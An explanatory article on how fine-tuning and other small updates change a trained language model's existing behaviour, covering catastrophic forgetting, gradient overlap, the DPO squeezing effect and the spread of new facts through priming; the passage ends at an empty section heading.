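# How small updates and new data affect existing behaviour in large trained models

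## What is an update, and how is a change in old behaviour measured?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers that scale the signals passing through the network. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model can translate, recall facts and write code. Developers then usually train it further on newer text, example conversations or scored tasks. Any such training is an update, and it changes parameters that the older abilities also depend on.

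A network that learns something new can start to fail at things it did correctly before. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is abrupt and severe. The review chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost entirely unable to learn one thing after another the way people do. Training on a new task also sometimes improves performance on old ones, which is called backward transfer. A single update can cause both forgetting and backward transfer, which makes its overall effect harder to measure.

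### One step of training

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the model is. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

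θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. If the slope for one parameter is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.0001, the step lowers that parameter by 0.00003. Practical training methods rescale the slopes, but the logic is the same. An update consists of anywhere from a few to many thousands of these steps, each computed from a small batch of examples.

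The formula includes only the loss on the current batch. If the batch consists of legal contracts, the calculation does not include the model's performance on arithmetic or French, but the step still changes parameters that both depend on. The gradient is also accurate only near the current parameters. A high learning rate makes the model learn faster, but it moves the parameters to where the gradient no longer predicts how the loss will change, even on the new data.

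### The kinds of update

Continued pretraining trains a model on different text but keeps the original task of predicting the next token. Developers use it to specialise a general model in code or mathematics, or to update its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers that people or another model wrote in advance. Its most common form, instruction tuning, trains a base model, which only continues the text it receives, to respond to requests.

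In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers of its own instead of being given example answers. A scoring procedure rates them, for instance by using a program to check the final result of a calculation, and the gradient step makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the others less so. Training on outputs sampled from the current model is called on-policy. The written examples used in supervised fine-tuning can be text that the model would almost never have produced, whereas a sampled answer is one it already had some chance of producing.

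Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits which numbers are trained, and developers can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a weight matrix W, so that the network computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have about 131,000 in total, or 0.8% as many. Removing B and A restores the old model exactly. While they are in place, BA acts on every input that passes through the layer, so the model's existing behaviour can change even though its original weights are frozen.

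Direct edits are a borderline case of an update. The editor selects one or a few weight matrices and calculates a change that makes the model give a new answer to a particular prompt, such as a question about who holds an office, instead of training the model at length.

"A small update" can therefore mean several things: few examples, a low learning rate, few trainable parameters, or a short distance between the old weights and the new. An update can be small in one of these senses without being small in the others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance for several public models of the Qwen2.5 family, dividing the size of the weight change by the size of the original weights. (Post-training usually means everything done to a model after pretraining.) The ratio was 0.6% for s1.1, a model fine-tuned on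 a small set of worked reasoning examples, 1.8% for OpenThinker, and just above 20% for its successor, OpenThinker3. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a product of continued pretraining on large amounts of code, it was 87%, more than a hundred times the ratio for s1.1.

### Old and new together, or new alone

The same new documents can enter a model in very different company. Suppose that a share p of each batch is new material and the rest comes from the old training data. The loss is then, on average,

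L = (1 − p) · L_old + p · L_new

When p is 0.05, L_old makes up most of the total, so if a step damages old behaviour and raises L_old, the following steps counteract the damage. This happens when a developer retrains on old and new data together. When p is 1, the first term vanishes and the model trains on new data alone, so no later step corrects the damage unless the new data happen to exercise the same ability. Replay, which mixes some old data or text generated by the model itself into the new data, lies between the two.

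Evidence about one setting does not carry over to the other. If a model loses its general knowledge after a week of training on medical text, that is evidence that the procedure is dangerous, but not that the same text would have done any harm as a twentieth of the pretraining data.

The size of p also does not capture the large effect that a small amount of unusual data can have. A few thousand peculiar examples may alter how a model behaves on subjects that do not appear in them. This problem differs from forgetting caused by a large volume of new training, and a method that protects against one may do little against the other.

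### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Psychologists discovered the problem while using neural networks as models of human memory, an approach then known as connectionism. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how the network first learned to answer all 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. It then trained only on the 17 sums that contain a 2. Within one to five rounds of this training, its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. Accuracy fell in the first rounds even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

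McCloskey and Cohen then trained a network on a task that had already been tested on people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked people to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), and then to learn the same syllables with different adjectives. People forgot the first list gradually. The network lost almost all of it after an amount of practice on the second list that made people forget only about half. Adding units to the network, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the connections did not solve the problem, but the network learned every pair without difficulty when it was trained on both lists together. So it had room for both lists, and it lost the first because it was trained on them one after the other.

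A year later Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested encoder networks, which learn to reproduce an input pattern at their output. He presented items one after another and then tested whether the network still recognised them, as a psychologist would test a person. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. A second failure has received less attention. As learning went on, the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones fell, or rose and fell irregularly, when it should have improved.

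French treats these results as part of a more general problem, the stability-plasticity dilemma. A memory has to be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough not to lose the old. A lookup table is perfectly stable, since writing a new entry leaves every other entry unchanged, but it has no answer for an input that is not in the table. A network with a single set of shared weights can answer inputs it has never seen, because what it learned from one example affects its response to similar ones. But because the weights are shared, new training can also change what the network learned earlier. Several early remedies reduced forgetting by making the network's internal patterns for different inputs overlap less, but French notes that these networks also generalised less well to new examples.

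The order of training may matter for animals as well. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food after a fixed delay. Rats that learned a 40-second delay and then an 8-second one relearned the 40-second delay no faster than if they had never learned it. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch rapidly between them. French suggests, as one reasonable interpretation, that learning the second delay completely erased the first, but a result about two delays in a laboratory may not extend to general knowledge.

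Unlike a large pretrained model, these small networks had learned almost nothing before the experiment began. French reports that in the early 1990s McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared in domains with a strong internal structure if the network first trained on a random sample from the domain. New items then resembled what the network had already learned and disturbed it little. Language is such a domain, and pretraining data is a very large sample of this kind. The 1989 result therefore shows that sequential training can erase old behaviour completely, but not how much a pretrained model will lose.

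### Loss, distance and average scores

The simplest way to measure change is to compare the model's loss before and after the update on text that resembles its pretraining data and was not used in the update. This requires no test questions or grading, and it detects very small shifts. A rise in loss from 2.00 to 2.05 means that the model now gives the correct next token about 5% less probability, in the geometric mean. But the average loss hardly changes when a model forgets rare facts. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a certain body of facts, and that the update cuts the model's probability for those tokens from 0.9 to 0.009. The average loss rises by less than 0.0005, which is too small to notice on a loss curve.

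KL divergence compares the two models' outputs with each other instead of with a correct answer. For a given prompt, let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that two models assign to output y. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The value is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on which distribution serves as the reference. Suppose that the old model chose evenly between two answers and the updated one gives them 99% and 1%. Weighted by the old model's probabilities, the divergence is 1.61; weighted by the new model's, it is 0.64. The first version is large when the update has nearly abandoned something the old model often did. The second is large when the new model often does what the old one rarely did. A reported KL figure means little without its direction and the set of prompts behind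 it, since two models can agree closely on old prompts and differ widely on new ones. Nor does the figure distinguish a harmful change from a harmless rewording.

Most users care whether the model still gets things right. This is usually measured by comparing its benchmark average, the share of correct answers on a fixed test, before and after the update. In an average, however, gains cancel losses. Harmon and colleagues object that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable, since remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare the two models question by question, counting a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer.

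Take an invented test of 1,000 questions with four options each, on which an update lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The average falls by 10 points. Raw forgetting, F, is 150 questions or 15%, and raw backward transfer, BT, is 50 questions or 5%, but the average reflects only the difference, F − BT. With the same totals, forgetting could have been anywhere from 10%, if none of the 200 wrong answers had become right, to 30%, if all of them had. If gains and losses were equal, the average would not change.

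### Taking out the lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are due to chance. A model that guesses correctly before the update and incorrectly after it hasn't forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate the part due to chance by assuming that, for each question, the model either answers from knowledge or picks one of the k options at random.

On that assumption every wrong answer is a failed guess. Guesses fail (k − 1)/k of the time, so if a is the accuracy, the wrong answers, 1 − a, are that fraction of all guesses. The share of questions that the model gets right by luck is therefore

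x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

In the example, 200 wrong answers before the update imply about 267 guesses, of which about 67 were lucky. The model knew the other 733 answers. A change from right to wrong by pure chance requires a lucky guess before and an error after, and if the two are independent their probabilities multiply:

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after) = 0.2 / 3 · 0.3 = 0.02

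Chance-adjusted forgetting is F − F_chance, with a minimum of zero. Here it is 15% minus 2 points, or 13%. Chance also accounts for 2 points of backward transfer, which leaves 3%. Harmon and colleagues classify forgetting below 10% as low, 10% to 20% as moderate and above 20% as high.

Harmon and colleagues' example of the correction contains a slip. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, so raw forgetting is 10%, and both the 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR in 2026 give the adjusted figure as "only about 6%". Under the formula in both versions, chance accounts for 2 of the 10 points, so the adjusted figure should be 8%.

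The independence assumption deserves more caution than the slip. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy takes the same test twice without being updated, guessing afresh each time on the questions it can't answer. It guesses on 26.7% of the questions, and on 5% of the test it will be right the first time and wrong the second (26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4). The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, which leaves 3.7 points of apparent forgetting in a model that has not changed. It subtracts too little because it uses the error rate over all questions, here 20%, whereas the model's guesses are wrong 75% of the time. By the same reasoning, the chance part in the worked example could be as high as 5 points instead of 2. Real models often favour the same option each time they are unsure, which reduces this noise by an amount that varies.

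Harmon and colleagues ran each test with at least three random seeds and compared their measure with a stricter one that counts a change only where two runs agree. The two measures were highly correlated across tests, which is good evidence that the original measure can be used to compare models or subjects, but weaker evidence that any single figure is accurate.

A low figure can also mean that there was little to lose. By the same reasoning as before, the share of answers that the model truly knew at the outset, and so the most it could forget, is

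F_max = (k · a_before − 1) / (k − 1)

This is 73% for a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, but less than 7% for one with 30% accuracy. The second model could forget everything and still score as having low forgetting.

### When a wrong answer is not a lost one

A change from right to wrong shows that the model no longer produced the correct answer under the test conditions. Those conditions greatly affected the results when Harmon and colleagues tested models specialised in code. Asked about an American president in chat format, with no examples, such a model might respond with a program that contained the answer, which the marking software missed. This made forgetting look large. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt began with a few worked examples showing the expected format. To catch other such cases, the researchers used a second language model to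 extract answers from the responses.

Psychologists met the same difficulty decades earlier. According to French, the first studies counted a pattern as forgotten if any part of the network's output was too far from the correct value. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured savings, the time the network needed to relearn the old material. They found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later work showed that networks do not always recover this quickly, so both measures stayed in use.

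Correct answers are only part of a model's behaviour. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation suite called CapTrack to track other kinds of change and applied it to models of up to 80 billion parameters. They found pronounced drift in robustness and in default behaviour, meaning what a model does when the user gives no specific instruction. A test of factual knowledge would not detect this drift, even when carefully corrected for guessing.

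## How does training on one example change answers to others?

If a gradient step is small, its effect on the answer to any input outside the batch follows from a short calculation.

### The effect of a single step

Let f(x) be a model's answer to input x, reduced for simplicity to one number. The model trains on an input u whose correct answer is y, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(f(u) − y)². Write e = y − f(u) for the error, which is positive when the answer is too low. The gradient of the loss is then −e · ∇f(u), where ∇f(u) lists how fast the answer to u would rise as each parameter increased. A gradient step moves the parameters the opposite way:

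Δθ = η · e · ∇f(u)

Now take another input, v, which is not in the batch. To find how far its answer moves, multiply each parameter's change by the slope of f(v) for that parameter, and add up the results:

Δf(v) ≈ ∇f(v) · Δθ = η · e · [∇f(v) · ∇f(u)]

The answer to v changes by the learning rate times the error at u times the overlap (dot product) of the two gradients. The overlap is positive when parameter changes that raise one answer also tend to raise the other, and negative when they tend to lower it. It is zero when the two answers depend on separate parameters, or when the positive and negative products cancel. The formula does not include the error at v, so the step moves the answer to v by the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong.

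Researchers call the table of these overlaps for all pairs of inputs the empirical neural tangent kernel, written K(v, u). "Empirical" means that they compute it for an actual network at its current parameters, so its entries can change during training. If the entries for all pairs of different inputs were zero, training on one example would not change the answers to any others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes this as an idealised case that rarely holds in language models.

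In a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient of the answer is simply x, and the formula is exact. If all inputs have length 1, the overlap of two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an answer that is 1 too low at the trained input, one step has these effects:

| Input | Cosine with the trained input | Change in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The trained input itself | 1 | +0.1 |
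| A similar input | 0.6 | +0.06 |
| An orthogonal input | 0 | 0 |
| A partly opposed input | −0.5 | −0.05 |

These changes can help or harm, depending on what the other answers were before the update. If the answer to the similar input was also 1 too low, its error shrinks to 0.94, which is called backward transfer. If it was correct, it becomes 0.06 too high, which is called interference.

A lower learning rate makes each of these changes smaller, but the model needs more steps to learn the new answer. Every step moves w along the direction of the trained input, so at any learning rate, when the trained answer has risen by 1, the answer to the similar input has risen by 0.6 and the answer to the partly opposed input has fallen by 0.5.

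The same reasoning extends to whole tasks. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) divides the table into blocks: K_AB holds the overlaps between old inputs and new ones, and K_BB holds the overlaps among the new inputs. If the overlaps stayed fixed and the model trained on the new task until it fitted it exactly, the old answers would shift by

Δf_A = K_AB · K_BB⁻¹ · (y_B − f_B)

The last factor is the list of initial errors on the new task. With one new input of length 1 and an old input at cosine 0.6 to it, the shift is 0.6 times the error, as in the linear example.

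### Overlap in many dimensions

If the gradients for two unrelated answers pointed in random directions, they would overlap very little in a model with many parameters. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions have entries of typical size 1/√d, so the product of each matching pair of entries is about 1/d. The d products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum, which is the overlap, is typically about √d · 1/d, or 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, so a step that moved the trained answer by 0.1 would move an unrelated one by about 0.001, up or down.

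A language model's gradients overlap more than random directions do. Questions about Peru's capital and currency, for example, both use what the network has learned about Peru, the form of a question and English. Suppose that each gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction and is otherwise random. Any two gradients then overlap by about 0.25, twenty-five times the figure for random directions, and adding dimensions does not reduce this overlap.

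Such a shared part matters even more when there are many new examples. Suppose a model trains on 100 new inputs whose answers are all 1 too low, until it gets them all right. If the overlaps are random and about 0.01, an old answer shifts by about 0.1. If all the overlaps are 0.25, the formula for whole tasks gives a shift of 0.97, so the old answer moves almost as far as if it had been in the training set. This is because the smallest change that raises all 100 answers is along the direction they share with each other and with the old answer. If half of the new answers had been too high instead, most of the shift would have cancelled.

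*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats a language model's factual knowledge as a memory in which the internal representation of a subject is the key to the stored answer. In this account, forgetting rises with the learning rate and with the accumulated overlap between new keys and old ones. It falls with the number of dimensions and with the margin by which the correct answer led its strongest rival before the update. Experiments on facts fit this account. When the new facts had random identifier strings as subjects, the model forgot no more than 4 percentage points of its old facts, even after a million new ones. With meaningful names, forgetting grew sharply as the number of new facts increased.

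The experiment also compared four kinds of key, with 10,000 new facts for each. Ranking them by their overlap in the base model gave the same order as ranking them by forgetting. Two rankings of four items would agree by chance one time in 24, so this is weaker evidence than the contrast between random strings and names. But overlap can be measured before any training, so it would be useful as a warning of forgetting.

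### Neighbouring answers in a language model

A language model's error is a list instead of a single number, with one entry for each token in its vocabulary. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapted the formula to this case. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each by the total, an operation called softmax. One step on u changes the log-probabilities at v by

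Δ log π(v) ≈ −η · A(v) · K(v, u) · G(u)

G(u) is the error, here the predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, G is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), and the step raises the first logit at u and lowers the other two. K(v, u) contains the gradient overlaps, one for each pair of logits. A(v) subtracts the average change in the logits at v, because raising every logit equally would leave the probabilities unchanged. The formula leaves out a remainder that shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

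Ren and Sutherland first illustrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network gave the label "4" a higher probability for both another image of a 4 and an image of a 9, while its output for a 0 hardly changed. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, tracked the overlaps between digit classes throughout training. Their sizes changed considerably, but their ranking stayed fairly stable after roughly the first 30 epochs (passes through the training set), so in that network at least, the inputs most affected by a single step were also the most affected over many steps.

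Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two datasets that pair every prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the probability of many other possible responses, most of which were not used in training. During supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, those responses steadily became more likely. The rejected responses, rephrased versions of the preferred ones, and even unrelated English sentences became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Random strings of words and scrambled versions of the preferred responses became less likely from the start.

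In the formula, this pattern results from two opposing effects. A training step that makes one response more likely also raises the probability of responses whose gradients overlap with it, but it pushes the others down because all the probabilities must sum to one. Early on, the error G is large and the first effect dominates for ordinary English. As the model learns the preferred response, G shrinks and the first effect weakens until the second outweighs it. Scrambled text overlaps so little with the preferred response that its probability only falls.

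The probability of one kind of response kept rising throughout training. This was the preferred response to a different training question, measured as an answer to the current one. Training raised the response's probability as an answer to its own question, and the increase carried over to the current question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with material that belongs to another.

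The experiments match the theory well, but part of the match depends on judgement. Ren describes choosing the tracked responses by heuristic criteria, such as whether a response suits the prompt and how many edits separate it from the preferred one. The rises and falls are therefore consistent with the formula, but they do not directly test how large the overlaps were.

### Making an answer less likely

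Some training methods raise the probability of good answers and also lower that of bad ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses and increases the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In its common off-policy form, both responses come from a fixed dataset, so the rejected one may already be very unlikely under the model. Ren and Sutherland show that lowering the probability of such a response further has a large side effect, which they call the squeezing effect.

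Suppose that a model chooses among three outputs with probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and that training lowers the third. The gradient of its loss with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities minus 1 for the third output, or (0.80, 0.19, −0.99). Lowering the output means stepping along this gradient instead of against it, so the first logit rises much more than the second. A deliberately large step of size 1 gives the following result:

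| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% | 88.4% |
| Second | 19% | 11.4% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected output could lose at most one percentage point of probability, but the most likely output gained more than eight. Nearly all of that gain came from the second output, which the step was not meant to affect. If the second output was the preferred answer, and the part of the update that raises its probability was too weak to offset this loss, the preferred answer became less likely.

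Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for logistic regression, a simple model with a softmax output, and report the same pattern in language models. During DPO, the probabilities of the preferred responses, the rejected responses and the other responses they tracked all fell. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response and measured the resulting sequence. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than that of the preferred response had risen during supervised fine-tuning. The most likely tokens do not necessarily make a good answer, and they suggest that the effect helps explain why over-trained models repeat phrases.

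If DPO does damage by lowering the probability of responses that are already unlikely, making those responses more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning and then running DPO as usual. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained the normal way, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

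*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to the curvature of the loss. When training lowers the probability of a response, the error grows fastest along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Because this error drives the updates, each step can make the next one larger, whereas ordinary training on a correct answer shrinks the error.

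### From one step to a whole run

The formula describes one small step, but an update consists of many. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested how far such a linear approximation holds. They trained LoRA matrices on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tracked individual facts that the models should keep. For each fact, they measured the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely alternative. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

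Researchers made small changes to the parameters along eight directions, chosen from the gradients of the margins, and measured how each margin responded over the rest of the training run. They used these measurements to predict the effects of other small changes. At a low learning rate, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.974 and 0.998. When they chose the directions at random, the correlation was 0.057, because the effects were smaller than the numerical noise in the network's calculations.

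Even so, Su and Zhang used this approximation to make five predictions about forgetting, which they registered in advance, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than the largest for which they had checked the approximation. These tests also used plain gradient descent. Under Adam, a common method that rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients, the effect of a small change stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

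The approximation was still useful for some facts. Su and Zhang used it to calculate an upper limit on the probability that a run would erase each fact. A simplified version of the limit, which assumes that the margins' sensitivity to the parameters stays constant, failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. For all 34 facts on which it failed, this sensitivity changed enough to outweigh the fact's distance from being forgotten, a condition that can be measured before the run. The complete version allows for this change and held in every condition, but it gives no guarantee for such facts, most of which survived anyway. Gradient overlaps can thus identify which answers a step will disturb, but they do not reliably predict which ones a long run will erase.

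### Mixing new data in, or training on it alone

An example with a single parameter, θ, puts numbers on the difference between mixing new data into the old and training on new data alone. Let the loss on the old data be θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on the new data be (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. A share p of new data gives the combined loss

L = (1 − p) · θ²/2 + p · (θ − 1)²/2

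The slope of the combined loss is θ − p, where p is the fraction of new data, so training settles at θ = p. With 1% new data, θ moves to 0.01 and the old loss rises by 0.00005. Further training changes nothing because the gradients from the old and new data cancel. If the model trains only on the same kind of new data, θ continues to 1 and the old loss rises to 0.5, which is 10,000 times the increase with the 1% mixture.

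| Training, starting from θ = 0 | Final θ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1% new data, until it settles | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.490 |
| 10% new data, until it settles | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 |
| New data alone, 1 step at η = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 |
| New data alone, 10 steps at η = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.061 |
| New data alone, until it settles | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

One step on the new data alone does no more damage than training to the end on a mixture with 10% new data. Training on the new data alone does more damage only if it continues past that step.

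The table also shows that the model trained on the 1% mixture has learned almost nothing from the new data, with a new loss of 0.490 against 0.5 at the start. With only one parameter, the model can move towards the new optimum only by moving away from the old one. A model with more parameters may be able to fit both the old and the new data. Suppose the new loss depends only on a second parameter, φ, which has no effect on the old loss. The gradients of the two losses then do not overlap, and training on any mixture that contains some new data moves φ all the way to its best value without harming old behaviour, although this takes longer when the share is small. Real updates lie somewhere between these two extremes, so a model may still learn new data that make up only a small share of the mixture.

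### Damage and the square of the share

In the one-parameter example, doubling the share of new data from 1% to 2% moves θ twice as far but multiplies the damage by four, from 0.00005 to 0.0002. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove a general version of this. Their subject is harmful data mixed into pretraining, but the mathematics holds for any second source. If θ₀ is the optimum for the old data, then a small share p of other data moves the optimum by

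θ_p − θ₀ ≈ −p · H⁻¹ · g

and raises the loss on old data by

Δ ≈ (p²/2) · gᵀ · H⁻¹ · G · H⁻¹ · g

Here g is the gradient of the new data's loss at θ₀. The matrix H describes how steeply the old training loss curves in each direction, and G does the same for the evaluation loss. The parameters move in proportion to the share, but the damage grows with its square because the old loss is flat at its optimum, so the first small movement in any direction barely raises it. The factor H⁻¹ means that the parameters move furthest in directions where the old loss curves least. Unusual data can also do disproportionate harm, since a gradient ten times as large has the same effect on the damage as a share ten times as large.

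The square law describes the average loss, and individual answers can change much more. Suppose the old data are two examples, with losses of (θ − 0.5)²/2 and (θ + 0.5)²/2. Their average is lowest at θ = 0. When 1% of new data moves θ to 0.01, the average rises by 0.00005, as before. But the loss on the first example falls by 0.00495 and the loss on the second rises by 0.00505, each about a hundred times the change in the average. These changes are roughly proportional to the share of new data, and they nearly cancel in the average only because the old optimum balances examples that pull θ in different directions.

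The proof requires both losses to be analytic near θ₀, a strong form of smoothness in which a power series describes each loss exactly. It also requires θ₀ to be a true optimum, where the old loss has zero slope and curves upward in every direction. The evaluation loss must have its minimum at the same point, and the share must be small.

Actual training can violate these conditions. Developers usually stop pretraining before the model reaches an optimum, and test data rarely match training data exactly, so the evaluation loss may still have a slope at θ₀. Suppose the evaluation loss in the one-parameter example is (θ + 0.1)²/2. Moving θ from 0 to 0.01 then raises the loss by 0.00105, with 0.001 from the slope and 0.00005 from the curvature. The slope's contribution grows in proportion to the share of new data, so it outweighs the quadratic part when the share is small. If the slope had the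 opposite sign, adding this small share of new data would lower the evaluation loss.

Large networks also have many directions in which the loss is almost flat. H⁻¹ is very large along these directions, so the formula predicts a larger parameter change than any finite training run produces. Halder and colleagues argue that this can make the damage scale as a non-integer power of the share, and such a power fitted the damage in their own pretraining runs.

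## How far does a single new fact spread?

Training a model on a little new text can change particular answers while leaving its average loss almost unchanged, because improvements on some text can offset declines on other text. Researchers have measured this most directly by training a model on one unusual text and then asking it about other things.

### One text at a time

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a collection of 1,320 short texts called Outlandish. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The researchers used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 110 texts for each keyword in 11 styles, ranging from plain true facts through fantastical stories and falsehoods to shuffled words.

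They ran a separate experiment for each text. While a model was training on other material, either instructions with answers or Wikipedia articles, they replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the chosen text for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. A single new fact here therefore means one text repeated 20 to 40 times.

One text, which begins with hurricanes, ends by claiming that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, of human skin and of polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Sun and colleagues call this priming, a term from psychology, and measure it with a ratio of probabilities:

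S_prime = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

The test prompts share the keyword's theme but have nothing to do with the text. A second ratio, the memorisation score, uses the text itself as the prompt:

S_mem = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

A score of 1 means no change. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" a hundredfold after one prompt, twentyfold after a second and threefold after a third. The priming score is 41. But if the first probability started at 0.001%, the model would still produce the word after the first prompt only once in a thousand attempts, so a high score doesn't always mean a visible change. Sun and colleagues checked this by letting the trained models continue the prompts, and the keyword appeared more often as the scores rose.

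Training on a text about a colour raised the keyword's probability far less after prompts about countries or jobs than after prompts about colours, but it still had some effect. When the researchers trained a model on two texts with different themes at the same time, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

### What predicts the spread

Sun and colleagues compared eight properties measurable before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model already gave the keyword in that text. Training tended to cause priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models.

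Sun and colleagues write that they do not yet know why surprising keywords cause more priming. A surprising keyword does need a larger change. To make it near certain, training must multiply a probability of 0.001% by 100,000, but a probability of 10% only by ten. If this caused the extra priming, priming should grow in step with memorisation. Over the first five training steps, it did so in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The size of the error on the first step does not explain the threshold either. That error is roughly 1 minus the keyword's probability, so it is 0.99 at a probability of 1% and 0.99999 at 0.001%. The first update is therefore almost equally strong at both probabilities, although they lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

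In another experiment, the text appeared once every 20 batches, or once in 160 examples. The link between the keyword's initial probability and its later priming was clear after only three appearances. The link was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the model's prompt instead of training on it.

All three model families date from 2023 or early 2024, and the Gemma and Llama models had only 2 and 7 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether the threshold is the same for much larger models. Ren and Sutherland saw carry-over between training questions in six other small models, which gives some independent support for the effect itself, but they did not test whether surprising answers spread further.

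### Two ways to contain it

If a keyword's low probability causes the spread, rewriting the text to make the keyword less surprising should reduce the spread. Sun and colleagues took the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, and had Gemini rewrite them to lead up to the keyword through related words. One text claimed that a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version first says that the banana is not its usual yellow, then calls it a bright red-orange, and finally vermilion. The rewrites cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

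Part of the drop could be chance, because scores chosen for being extreme tend to fall when measured again. Two other kinds of rewriting, rephrasing the text and spelling out its consequences, serve as a check, and both reduced priming less than the intermediate words did.

The second remedy changes the update instead of the text. At the end of training, the researchers compared every parameter with its old value and restored the 8% that had changed most. In PaLM-2 the median priming score fell by 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Gemma and Llama gave similar results, on four of the 12 keywords.

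Sun and colleagues found this by accident. Earlier work had shown that keeping only the largest changes is enough to preserve what a model has learned. Here, keeping only the top 15% preserved memorisation, but it also preserved priming. The changes needed to recall the keyword therefore seem to exist in more than one part of the update, while priming depends mainly on the largest changes. The reason for this is unclear, and so is the right threshold. Restoring 4% instead of 8% reduced priming only mildly, so the threshold may have to be found again for each model.

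### When the consequences do not follow

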